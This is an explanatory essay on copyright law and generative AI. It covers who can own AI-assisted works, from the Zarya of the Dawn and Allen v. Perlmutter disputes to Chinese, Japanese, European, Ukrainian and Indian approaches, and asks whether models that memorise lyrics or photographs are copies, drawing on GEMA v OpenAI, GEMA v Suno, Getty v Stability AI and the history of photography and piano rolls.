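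According to the Office, a writer or film-maker who uses AI to assist their own creative work keeps copyright in the result. Someone who feeds their own drawing into a system has copyright in whatever part of the drawing remains perceptible in the output. A person can also gain copyright by creatively editing or arranging AI material, but the Office did not accept prompts alone as a basis for copyright.

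The Copyright Office treated the parts of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* separately. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the story and made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, using what Kashtanova called "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the book without knowing that Midjourney had been used, and began to cancel the registration when it found out. In February 2023 it issued a narrower registration, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the pictures and words on each page, but not the individual pictures.

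A publisher who reprints pages of the comic therefore needs Kashtanova's permission, while someone who prints one unedited picture of the heroine on a mug probably does not. *Feist* allows the same protection for compilations of facts, and a comic page requires many more creative choices than Rural's telephone listings did. The Office also told Kashtanova that the new certificate did not exclude edits to individual pictures that were themselves human authorship.

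One prompt in the *Zarya* file shows why the Office gave prompting so little weight. It asked for a holographic, elderly white woman named Raya, with curly hair, inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. Midjourney returned a generic science-fiction setting and a woman who is not elderly. It also added a viewscreen and content on the screen, neither of which the prompt mentioned.

Applicants who accept this division generally get a registration. In January 2025 the Office said it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. A year later it told a court it had granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI. The figures do not show how much of each work the registrations cover.

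### 624 prompts

Jason Allen rejected the division. In 2022 he set out to make a picture of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera on a stage in front of a large round window. He typed a description into Midjourney, which returned four pictures in about a minute. He checked which parts of the description the system had followed, reworded it and tried again. By his count, he did this at least 624 times.

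In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) estimated that he spent about 114 hours generating and studying pictures, allowing one minute to generate each set and ten to study it. He compared himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps failing to capture the scene, and noted that the world record for takes of one scene with dialogue is 148. He picked one picture from a set he liked, asked for variations on it and chose among those. He then enlarged the result, removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. The finished picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair.

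Allen applied to register it in September 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning Midjourney. The examiner knew about the software from news coverage of the prize and asked for the prompts. Allen declined, saying that sharing them could be like explaining a magic trick. Instead, he described the kinds of instructions he had given on subject, genre, tone, realism, colour, composition and style.

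The examiner accepted that Allen had added creative authorship after Midjourney produced the image, and offered to register that part if he excluded the Midjourney image with a brief statement on the form. He refused and asked twice for reconsideration. His second request was denied in September 2023, and a year later he sued in the federal court in Colorado. He said that copying had crushed his ability to earn money from the picture, which someone was selling on Etsy without permission. He also complained that an Australian had put the whole picture into his own artwork and written that this wasn't theft because Allen never had any rights.

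According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen's first lawyer tried to leave the case in April 2025 because Allen could not pay all of his legal bills. The judge refused, and Allen then hired a lawyer who was also representing Thaler. That lawyer was therefore arguing in Washington that a work could be copyrighted without a human author, while arguing in Colorado that Allen's work could be copyrighted because it had one.

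### Conceiving and executing

Allen and the Office each read the Register's 1965 question, whether a machine had "conceived and executed" the expression, in their own favour.

Allen argues that a work lacks a human author only if a machine both conceived and executed it, so the test cannot exclude him because he conceived the opera scene. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) contends that the author must both conceive and execute the expression, and that having an idea, delegating the work and approving the result do not amount to authorship.

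Neither reading works if taken literally. Allen's would make a customer who asks a system for a sad poem its author, because the customer conceived it. The Office's would cast doubt on Sarony's authorship, because he employed a cameraman to work the camera. Allen raised this problem, citing Farley's article. The Office correctly answered that the Supreme Court had not considered the cameraman, but that does not explain why Sarony could delegate taking the photograph and Allen could not delegate making the picture.

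The Office has a better answer in its cases about people who commission work. A man who assembled a set of maps and directed a printer in specific detail could be the author of the printed composite, since the printer only had to transcribe it. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author, because she only described the program they wrote. A builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author either. A person can leave the execution to others and still be the author if the instructions already contain the expression. Sarony had arranged the scene that his cameraman recorded, but Midjourney had no such scene to record.

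### Predictability

Allen's comparison with photography also rests on cases about luck. In his motion, summarised in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he describes unintended and unforeseen results as a cornerstone of creative work. Zapruder did not know what he was about to film, and Jackson Pollock did not place each drop of paint.

The Office replied with examples of generated images. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" in Midjourney produced twelve green owl-shaped jugs, each with a different shape, shade and pair of eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four rabbits. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. Midjourney's instructions told users that the system would randomise whatever they left out, and warned that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce an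 image with a cake.

Unlike Midjourney, a camera will produce nearly the same photograph for two people who use the same lens from the same spot at the same moment. The Copyright Office said that randomness did not itself rule out copyright and mattered only as evidence of how much of the image came from Midjourney. This reasoning is sounder than objecting to randomness itself, because a system that drew the same owl every time would be predictable, yet the person who asked for an owl would still not have designed it.

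The photography cases suggest that the difference lies in how much a choice determines. Zapruder's choice of where to stand fixed the angle of every frame, whether or not he thought about it. Allen's choice of Victorian dresses left open how many women there would be, what each one wore and where the light fell. Both choices are visible in the result, but the dispute is about whether a choice like Allen's counts as expression or only as an idea. Photographers have an advantage on that point, regardless of talent, because a camera records the view from the chosen position without filling in details the photographer left open.

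Allen weakened his own case by keeping his prompts secret, because a very detailed prompt might have persuaded a judge. The Office observed that he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the particular dresses or the placement of the lights.

### Selection

Allen also pointed out that, like him, photographers take hundreds of pictures and keep one. He relied on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 case about mezzotints (prints made from engraved metal plates) of old paintings. The court remarked that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the accidental change and hold copyright in it.

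The Office said that the engraver's slip was still the engraver's own mark, while Allen was trying to adopt marks he had not made. It compared him to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. Allen's lawyers had partly conceded the point in a footnote, writing that picking one shell from a beach may not make a person its owner.

Unlike the collector, a photographer choosing from a contact sheet is already the author of every frame, including the rejected ones, because the photographer decided where to stand and when to open the shutter. Choosing the best frame adds to that authorship. If Allen was not the author of any of the four pictures in a set, choosing one of them does not obviously make him its author. The argument from selection therefore depends on the argument that his prompts made him the author.

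Selection can count as authorship when someone combines several things, as Kashtanova did. If Allen had built his scene from parts of twenty Midjourney pictures, the Office would presumably have treated the combination as his.

### Editing

Allen and the Copyright Office disagree less about editing than the lawsuit suggests. Photographers, including Sarony, have long retouched their pictures, and the Office agrees that Allen could hold a copyright in his Photoshop changes. It refuses only to register the picture as a whole, because the figures, poses, composition and lighting remained almost identical to Midjourney's output.

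It compares this to a new edition of an old novel. A publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations can register those, but must exclude the novel. A registration on these terms would probably protect little of Allen's picture, because his retouching was modest and anyone could lawfully copy the rest.

Even if courts fully accepted the camera analogy, Allen's copyright might not cover the whole image. In one case that Allen cited, over a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his back, the appeals court in Boston held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them. By the same logic, Allen's copyright would cover what he contributed but not what Midjourney supplied. The parties to every infringement suit would then have to argue about which was which, using the prompts as evidence.

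The Office quoted the Meshwerks ruling that judges look at the finished product, not the process, to show that Allen's 114 hours were irrelevant. Yet it decided his case by asking how he had made the picture. Allen says this amounts to policing an artist's methods. The Office replies that it never doubted the picture was creative and needed to know only whose creativity it was. The distinction makes sense, but an examiner can apply it only by asking about the process. As examiners foresaw in 1965, an applicant who says nothing about the software may get a registration that an honest applicant would not.

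### Waiting for the judge

Judge William Martínez of the federal court in Colorado has the case. The law firm McBrayer reported that the parties had finished their arguments and expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The suit was still open in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

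The standard of review could matter as much as the analogy. Judges defer to an agency's findings of fact, but a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires them to interpret statutes independently. Allen stresses this requirement. The Office says it only applied settled law to the facts, so the judge should uphold the refusal if it was reasonable. It also argues that the judge cannot order a registration, and that if Allen wins, his application should go back to the agency to be reconsidered.

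A ruling for the Office could also be narrower than it appears from the headlines. The Office wrote in a footnote that the case does not concern the image models released since early 2025, which let users change a picture step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected what Midjourney did with the next one, and each time he could only accept the whole picture or try again. Mei had the same problem when a request for a more American man produced a different man. A user who can keep the man and change only his hat is doing something much closer to retouching. The Office concedes nothing by leaving this question open, since its 2025 report limited the rule on prompts to current technology. But it will have to decide when a long series of small instructions amounts to authorship.

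### China and the camera

A Chinese court had accepted a version of Allen's argument before he sued. In *Li v. Liu*, decided on 27 November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the author of a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion and posted online. Liu, a blogger, had used the picture without Li's watermark to illustrate a poem. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

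The judges relied on the history of photography. Cameras, and later smartphones, had reduced the work of making a picture, but a photograph still qualified for copyright if it reflected the photographer's original intellectual input. Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first results. The judges ruled out the system as an author because Chinese law limits authorship to people and organisations. They also ruled out its developers because they had not decided what this picture would look like.

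Li had shown that changing a prompt or a parameter produced a different picture, and the judges took this as a sign that the result depended on personal choices. The American Office drew the opposite conclusion from the owl pitchers, where the picture changed even though the prompt stayed the same. Both can happen with the same kind of system, because a user can influence the picture without determining it. The two authorities disagree over whether that influence is enough for copyright.

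Later Chinese rulings have gone both ways, depending largely on the evidence. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon that its maker generated with Midjourney and edited in Photoshop. In Zhangjiagang, a designer lost a claim over pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer could not reproduce the pictures or show a process of deliberate choice. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat-themed pendant because the claimant had kept no record of making it and offered only a reconstruction. A claimant like Allen, who withheld his prompts, might well have lost in Beijing too.

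### Japan and Europe

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance in 2024 that falls between the American and Chinese positions. Under it, neither making many attempts nor merely choosing among the results is a creative contribution in itself, but checking each output and revising the instructions in response, as Allen described doing, may be. The guidance does not bind judges, and Japanese courts have had little chance to apply it. In November 2025 police in Chiba referred a man to prosecutors for using another person's AI-generated picture without permission. The picture's maker said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The referral shows only that the police thought the picture could be a protected work.

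European claimants must show that a work is the author's own intellectual creation. In 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague dismissed a claim over a picture of hands signing a contract, which the claimant had generated with DALL-E. His only evidence that he had written the prompt was his own word, and the court thought that a prompt might in any case be only a theme or an idea. An Italian statute of September 2025 confirms that copyright covers works of human creation, including those made with AI tools, if they result from the author's intellectual work. Judges must still decide how much work is enough, as the US Copyright Office had to with Allen's picture.

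### Ukraine and India

Ukraine's copyright statute, in force since January 2023, created a sui generis right in objects that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation. The right lasts 25 years from the start of the year after the object was generated. The object need not be original, but it must differ from similar existing ones. The right does not include moral rights.

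This right is roughly what the British computing industry asked for in the 1980s and did not get, and it avoids the contradiction that Goold found in section 9(3). Much like the German right in ordinary photographs, it does not require a claimant to show creativity. The statute is less clear about who holds the right. It names both the owners of rights in the program and its licensed users, so a developer and a customer could each claim the same picture unless their contract says who holds the right.

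Indian law already treated the person who causes a computer-generated work to be created as its author. In 2026 the Indian Copyright Office refused to accept an AI system as an author, but accepted that copyright may protect AI-generated work. Thaler applied for registration there in 2022, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. India and the United States both reject machines as authors, but the Indian statute can supply a human owner where American law finds none. If Indian judges accept that a person who types a prompt causes the picture to be created, an applicant there could qualify without making 624 attempts, as Allen did.

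## Whether an AI model is a copy of the works it can repeat

An AI output can copy an older work whether or not anyone owns the output. Judges must also decide whether the model that produced it is a copy. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and nobody can read a song in them. In 1908, Justice Day gave much the same reason for holding that a piano roll was not a copy. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model is a copy and gave different answers.

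### How a model comes to hold a song

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, its developers feed it text and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. From most text the model learns only general patterns. After "I'm half", for example, it might assign a reasonable probability to each of "asleep", "Irish" and "done". But the chorus of "Daisy Bell", a music-hall song of 1892, appears word for word on many web pages. Someone who types "Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer, do, I'm half" will probably get "crazy" and then the rest of the line.

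The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so small differences matter. Suppose forty tokens of a lyric remain. If the model gives each correct token a 99 percent chance, it will produce all forty about two times in three. If it gives each one a 30 percent chance, the chance of producing all forty is less than one in a hundred billion billion.

According to *The Files are in the Computer*, by Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. The New York Times gave examples when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. When given the start of an article on New York's taxi trade, GPT-4 reproduced the next several paragraphs with only scattered changes, such as dropping "signature" from "signature yellow cabs".

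### Nine German songs

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. ChatGPT had returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works in order to analyse them. It also argued that owners who put lyrics online had implicitly agreed to their use, according to the law firm CMS.

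The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The judges compared the original lyrics with the chatbot's output to determine whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained them. A short request could not have supplied the words, so they must have come from the model. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a remark that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%".

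The judges then held that the stored lyrics were reproductions, even though they existed only as probabilities spread over many parameters. According to the headnotes in the official German text of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a memorised lyric has a physical form in the model, and people can make it perceptible indirectly. This reasoning resembles the American definition of a copy since 1976, which includes objects that people can read only with a machine.

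According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), the court accepted that the mining exception covers the copying needed to prepare training data, but not the training itself. Retaining a lyric in a model goes beyond analysing it. GEMA lost one smaller claim, over altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong source. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) described the case as pending before the Munich appeal court.

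### Getty's photographs

Getty Images, the stock-photo agency, sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that the company had used millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped its claims over training and outputs but kept one about imports, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. British law forbids a business to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making its weights in Britain would have infringed copyright.

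Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this argument on 4 November 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she held that an "article" can be intangible, so an AI model can be one. But she decided that a model that has never stored the photographs is not an infringing copy of them. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model had learnt in training.

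According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty never said that Stable Diffusion stored any of its pictures. Smith therefore did not have to consider a model that can repeat a particular photograph. She would have had to if the case had involved the picture of Ann Graham Lotz that researchers got out of Stable Diffusion.

This makes the two rulings less opposed than they look. In Munich, the models had reproduced nine texts almost intact, while in London nobody tried to show that the model contained a particular photograph. Neither court followed Day in requiring that people be able to read a copy. Smith rejected Getty's claim because the weights held no pictures. Her description of the weights as patterns learnt in training could still weaken a songwriter's claim in London, because a memorised lyric also fits that description.

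Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case in November 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. If Smith's decision stands, a developer can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain without the model itself being an infringing copy, at least where nobody proves memorisation.

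### The toothpick

Cooper and Grimmelmann reach the same conclusion as the Munich court under the American definition of a copy. They reason that if a model can output a near-exact copy of an article, the article was in the model before anyone typed a prompt. Memorisation happens during training, and the repeated text is a result of it. They take no position on who should win the lawsuits, since a copy may still be lawful.

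OpenAI said that the Times got its examples by misusing ChatGPT in ways that ordinary users do not. The economist Tyler Cowen jokingly made the same point. He wrote that, by the newspaper's logic, toothpick makers infringe copyright, because someone who measured a toothpick's length precisely enough and turned the number into letters could find any message, including that day's New York Times.

You can find an article in a toothpick only if you already have the article, because all the information is in the instructions for measuring. The joke does not fit the German case, where GEMA used simple prompts and the model returned the lyrics. A fair test would be whether the output contains more of the work than the prompt did.

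A better reply is that models do memorise works, but the whole model should not be treated as a copy. A model has memorised some of its training works and learned general things from the rest. A court that classifies it as an infringing copy might stop its distribution because of nine songs. The maker of a piano roll knew which song it held, whereas a developer does not know in advance what a model will memorise. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that developers affect the amount memorised through their choice of data and training method, and can retrain a model to reduce it. They admit that this may be trivially easy or impractically hard, depending on the model. Their argument is strong on whether a copy exists but offers much less guidance on what a judge should order, and the reply is strongest on that question.

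Whether a model is a copy matters even when its developer blocks infringing outputs. A filter can stop the model from printing song lyrics, but the lyrics remain in the weights. If the model is itself a copy, giving it to someone else may infringe even if no user ever sees the lyrics. Companies that publish their weights are most exposed, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

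### Tunes without notes

The same Munich court ruled against Suno, an American music generator, on 31 July 2026. GEMA had sued over six works, including "Rasputin", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". It had prompted Suno with each song's title, complete lyrics and a broad genre such as "80s synth pop". Suno said any resemblance came from these very specific prompts. The lyrics in the outputs prove little because GEMA had typed them in, but the prompts contained no notes, so the tunes are better evidence.

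The judges compared the music in detail, found the outputs substantially similar, and held that the songs remained in the model's parameters. They held Suno rather than its users responsible, but rejected GEMA's claim that merely offering the model communicated the songs to the public. They also ordered Suno to stop copying the songs for training in the United States, reasoning that American fair use does not protect training when the model memorises and repeats songs.

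In TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno*, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz doubts that this part of the order will survive, and cannot see an American court enforcing it. He agrees that a model infringes if it can substantially reproduce a song from its training data. But he wants courts to look at how people use these systems, since hardly anyone who wants to hear "Rasputin" would ask Suno for it when the original is on YouTube. The rarity of such use is a good reason to award low damages, but it does not show that the song is missing from the model. The ruling was not final when Reed Smith reported it.

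### Gemini and the Hungarian news sites

The first AI case at the EU Court of Justice is mainly about outputs. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google over answers its Gemini chatbot gave between June 2023 and May 2024. Gemini can fetch web pages while composing an answer, so it can repeat an article it never memorised. The claim rests on a right related to copyright, which the EU gave press publishers in 2019 to protect their investment.

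On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, treated the questions about training as hypothetical in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits training, but warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional. If the judges follow him, they will not decide whether a model is a copy. One judge asked about memorisation at the hearing in March, and Google's lawyer conceded that nobody could fully rule it out, according to Courthouse News.

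The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), sets out Advocate General Szpunar's test for outputs. A chatbot may report the facts in an article, because the publisher's right protects only its expression of them. Whether the chatbot infringes the reproduction right depends on whether it reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and on whether its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. In *Infopaq* eleven words could be enough to infringe copyright, so Szpunar's test gives chatbots more room, though it concerns a different right.

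Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), a study funded by Google, would place the responsibility on users. That fits badly with a system that selects which articles to fetch and determines how closely to follow them. The court has not yet ruled, and although it usually takes its adviser's opinion seriously, it is free to depart from it.

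### A price set by law

In 1909 Congress gave composers a new right and limited it with a compulsory licence in the same statute. The royalty was two cents, about five percent of a roll's price. If the Munich court is correct, songwriters already have a right against AI companies, and they can refuse a licence or ask for more than a legislature would give them. GEMA asked for 30 percent of a provider's net income in the licence terms for generative AI that it published in September 2024, before it sued.

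Record companies have also made their own deals. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio, another music generator, in October 2025, and the two agreed to build a licensed service. Warner Music made deals with both Udio and Suno the next month. Because Warner licensed two competitors, instead of signing an exclusive contract as publishers had with Aeolian, it gave legislators less reason to fear a monopoly.

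India has come closest to the American solution of 1909. In December 2025 a committee set up by its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could use any work they had lawful access to, owners could not refuse, and a single body would collect royalties at rates set by a government-appointed panel. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, dissented and favoured an exception for data mining.

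The proposal goes further than the American licence, which let owners keep a song off rolls. The committee also tied payment to the developer's revenue. A roll maker could count its rolls and pay for each, but nobody can count how often a model uses one song among millions, so the collecting body would have to divide the money by some other measure.

European politicians have been less willing to take away copyright owners' right to refuse. In early 2026 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into payment for past training, but rejected a global licence that would let developers use everything for a flat fee. Most respondents to the British government's consultation wanted developers to need permission in every case. British ministers do not appear to have proposed a statutory licence.

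EU law may also restrict what a member state can impose. A Belgian statute, which is not about AI, provides for supervised negotiations between press publishers and online services. It also gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services, which they cannot sign away. According to the CJEU's press release of 19 November, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar accepts both ideas in principle. But he says a publisher must be able to refuse the use or allow it for free, and both sides must be free to walk away. A licence like India's would not meet those conditions for press articles.

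The freedom to refuse helps only publishers who are in a position to use it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* assumes publishers can bargain with Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. Small publishers who depend on Google for readers may have to accept whatever it offers, and a rate fixed by law could be better for them.

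## Which features shaped the past outcomes

Four explanations could account for how lawmakers classified each new machine and its products. They may have protected a product when a person controlled how it turned out. They may have responded to money and lobbying, followed the wording of a statute, or put the product into the existing category that fitted best. The table lists the facts relevant to each explanation.

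| Episode | Human choice a court could point to | Organised industry asking | Organised group harmed | Existing category that fitted | Treaty or trade pressure | Final classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, US | Yes: pose, costume, light | Unclear | Not at first; the press by the 1890s | Partly: prints | None | Full copyright for the photographer |
| Photographs, Europe | Yes | Britain yes, alongside painters; France, single studios; Germany unclear | Painters who worked from photographs | Drawings in France, paintings in Britain | None until the 1990s | Full copyright in France and Britain; a short separate right in Germany |
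| Piano rolls, US | Yes: the composer's | Yes: publishers and Aeolian | Yes: rival roll makers and record companies | No | Yes, against composers until 1908 | Not a copy, but subject to a composer's right with a compulsory licence |
| Programs, US | Yes | Yes: large computer companies | Weakly: makers of compatible products | Yes: literary works | Yes, towards copyright | Literary work, with narrow protection beyond the text |
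| Computer output, US | Sometimes | No | No | Only if the computer was a tool | None | Copyright only with a human author |
| Computer output, Britain | Sometimes | Yes: computing industry | No | Borrowed from films | None | Copyright for whoever made the arrangements |

Some entries are judgement calls. For example, nobody has established who asked Congress to protect photographs in 1865. Several scholars credit the fame of Mathew Brady, the Civil War photographer, but Farley notes that the legislative history does not confirm this. The last sections of the bill that Thomas Jenckes introduced in 1864, as transcribed by Mostly IP History, gave photographers the sole right to any name, imprint or monogram they used to mark their work. Only studios with a name worth copying needed that right, so Jenckes had probably talked to some of them, but this is thin evidence of a lobby.

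Photography was already a large trade. *Copyright and Creativity* (Galbi 2003) counts 3,154 daguerreotypists and photographers in the 1860 census and 7,558 in 1870. Farley cites an older estimate of 10,000 daguerreotypists by the mid-1850s, which the census does not support.

### Human control

Human control explains the American rule on computer output best, because officials had been asking since 1965 whether a person or a machine determined the expression. It also explains why Sarony won. It does not explain the American photograph cases as a group. Zapruder's film was protected although he had little control over it, and the Bridgeman transparencies were not protected although their photographers had a great deal of control.

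The European outcomes are harder to explain by the photographer's creative choices. A photographer posing a sitter in 1876 made the same choices in Paris as in Berlin, but French law could protect the portrait for the photographer's life plus fifty years, while German law protected it for five.

Human creative choice does not explain all of these outcomes. Composers chose every note on a piano roll and still lost in 1908, because the dispute was about copying, not authorship. Programmers' choices explain why a program can have an author, but not why the appeals court in Boston left Lotus's menus unprotected after accepting that the developers had made expressive choices. The British clause on computer-generated works contradicts the explanation, since it applies only when there is no human author.

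Farley argues that the judges of 1884 built their idea of the photographer as author out of the debates of their own time, and that this idea therefore gives little guidance in later disputes. Census records support the view that the judges were not just recording common opinion. Galbi shows that census officials listed photographers under manufacturing until 1900 and moved them to "professional service" only in 1910, twenty-six years after the Supreme Court called the photographer Sarony an author.

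Human choice does seem to affect whether a claimant can be called an author in the ordinary sense. When legislators wanted to protect something made without human choice, they created a separate right, as in Germany, or deemed someone to be the author, as in Britain.

### Money and lobbying

According to *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989), Congress has mostly left the drafting of copyright law to the industries it affects. In 1905 the Librarian of Congress called a conference to prepare a new statute. He invited authors, publishers, photographers, libraries and printers' unions, among others, but not the makers of piano rolls, records or films. One record-company representative heard about the meetings and attended uninvited.

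The conference produced a bill that would have made unlicensed rolls and records illegal. At the 1906 hearings, the companies that had not been invited to the conference complained about how the bill had been drafted, which helped to stall it. Members of the two congressional committees split into four camps, and no version reached a vote. The manufacturers got their two-cent licence only after they joined the negotiations.

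Film producers learned the same lesson at greater cost after staying away from the hearings. The Kalem Company filmed the novel *Ben Hur* without permission, lost in the Supreme Court in 1911 and paid $25,000 to settle. Producers then asked Congress for relief, bargained with the theatre industry and got an amendment in 1912. Litman points out that the amendment disadvantaged novelists and other writers of non-dramatic works, who had not been part of the talks.

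*Copyright's Communications Policy* (Wu, 2004) models these fights as a conflict between an established industry, such as sheet-music publishing, and a challenger that can distribute the same works more cheaply, sometimes because it does not pay for them. The established firms can use copyright either to shut the challenger out or to take a share of its income. Both sides would settle quickly if they knew what the government would do. Because they do not know, each spends money trying to persuade the government.

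The 1908 ruling removed some of that uncertainty. Publishers had failed in both the courts and Congress, so they looked unlikely to win full control, but Congress might still side with them against the manufacturers later. A royalty of two cents a copy was better for both sides than continuing to fight.

Wu's account is the most convincing explanation of the piano-roll licence, and Wu offers it mainly for rules of that kind. It explains much less about photographs. Studios in France, Britain and Germany had similar commercial interests but received different rights, and in the United States the organised lobbying on record came from the press, which wanted relief from photographers' lawsuits.

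Programs are a mixed case. Litman calls the 1980 software amendment a "single, notable exception" to industry bargaining, because CONTU, a commission of experts, wrote its text. The large computer companies wanted much the same thing, so their influence is hard to separate from the commissioners' own judgement. American computer output fits the bargaining explanation well enough, since nobody lobbied and Congress did nothing. In Britain, industry lobbying explains why Parliament adopted a clause on it, but the lobbyists had asked for a related right and got copyright with a deemed author.

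Scholars still disagree about how much bargaining shaped the American statute of 1976. According to notes on the *29th Annual BTLJ BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026), Litman said that the Copyright Office first drafted proposals largely on its own, and copyright lawyers hated them. In Litman's account, the Office then started over and had the interested groups negotiate the substance and often the wording. Menell, another speaker, saw a steadier process in which the Office's proposal mostly survived nine years in Congress. If Menell is right, officials were responsible for some of what this explanation attributes to lobbyists.

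### The wording of the statute

Justice Day decided *White-Smith* on the meaning of "copy". Justice Miller had an easier case in 1884 because Congress, in extending copyright in photographs to their "authors" in the 1865 Act, had already assumed that photographs could have authors, which was the question before the Supreme Court.

In other cases, the statutory wording settled little. French judges protected photographs under a 1793 statute written before photography existed, while German legislators wrote new provisions to cover them. Two American trial judges disagreed about whether a chip holding a program met the 1976 definition of a copy. Congress had not defined "author", so American judges and officials had to work out whether a machine could be one. Britain has the most explicit text of all, but lawyers disagree about whether it protects anything.

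Litman, in *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History*, observes that judges applying the 1976 Act relied mainly on older decisions about the statute it replaced. Wu doubts that statutory wording decided even *White-Smith*. He thinks the case could have gone either way, and notes that the ruling limited the publishers' market power, whether or not the justices meant it to. Any motive to limit that power is inferred from the result, since Day's opinion did not discuss competition.

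### Old categories

Lawmakers and judges often reused existing law. Congress applied the rules for prints to photographs, French judges treated photographs as drawings, and the British drafters of 1988 took the word "arrangements" from film law. Classifying programs as literary works also gave American companies protection abroad without a new treaty.

But courts and legislators did not always use a suitable category when one existed. A federal court refused in 1866 to treat photographs as prints, and German legislators kept them out of the statute for visual art. Piano rolls fitted no category that helped composers, yet Congress gave composers a right within thirteen months of the Supreme Court's 1908 ruling on the rolls. CONTU classed the computer with the typewriter, but only by assuming that a person always determined the output.

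How well a product fits an existing copyright category is also easier to see after the law has classified it. Programs now seem obviously to be texts, but John Hersey thought they were just as obviously machine parts. A fair test of whether fit shaped the outcomes would need a product that fitted well and still lost.

### Typefaces

A typeface is a set of drawn letters, so it fits the category of pictorial works at least as well as a program fits literature. The Copyright Office nonetheless refused to register one for Eltra, a manufacturer of typesetting equipment, and Eltra sued. The trial judge compared typefaces to the statuettes that the Supreme Court had protected even though they served as lamp bases, but the Fourth Circuit upheld the refusal in *Eltra Corporation v. Ringer* (1978).

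The Copyright Office's *Policy Decision on Copyrightability of Digitized Typefaces* (1988) quotes the 1976 House committee, which did not regard a typeface as a copyrightable pictorial work. The Senate had passed a weaker design right that might have covered typefaces, but the House had doubts even about that, and the right never became law. Fordham IPLJ's *Open Type Questions* (2021) attributes the exclusion to the risk that a publisher could face an injunction or damages without knowing that its printer was using an infringing typeface.

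The Office asked for comments again when typefaces became digital. Of the 19 it received, eleven supported registration and two opposed it, but the Office refused. Supporters had argued that the data describing a letter's shape were like a cookbook, which has copyright even though the food does not. The Office thought they were more like a list of ingredients, because the letter's shape determined the data. It was willing to register an original program for digitising letters in general, but said that using a computer did not affect whether the letters themselves qualified.

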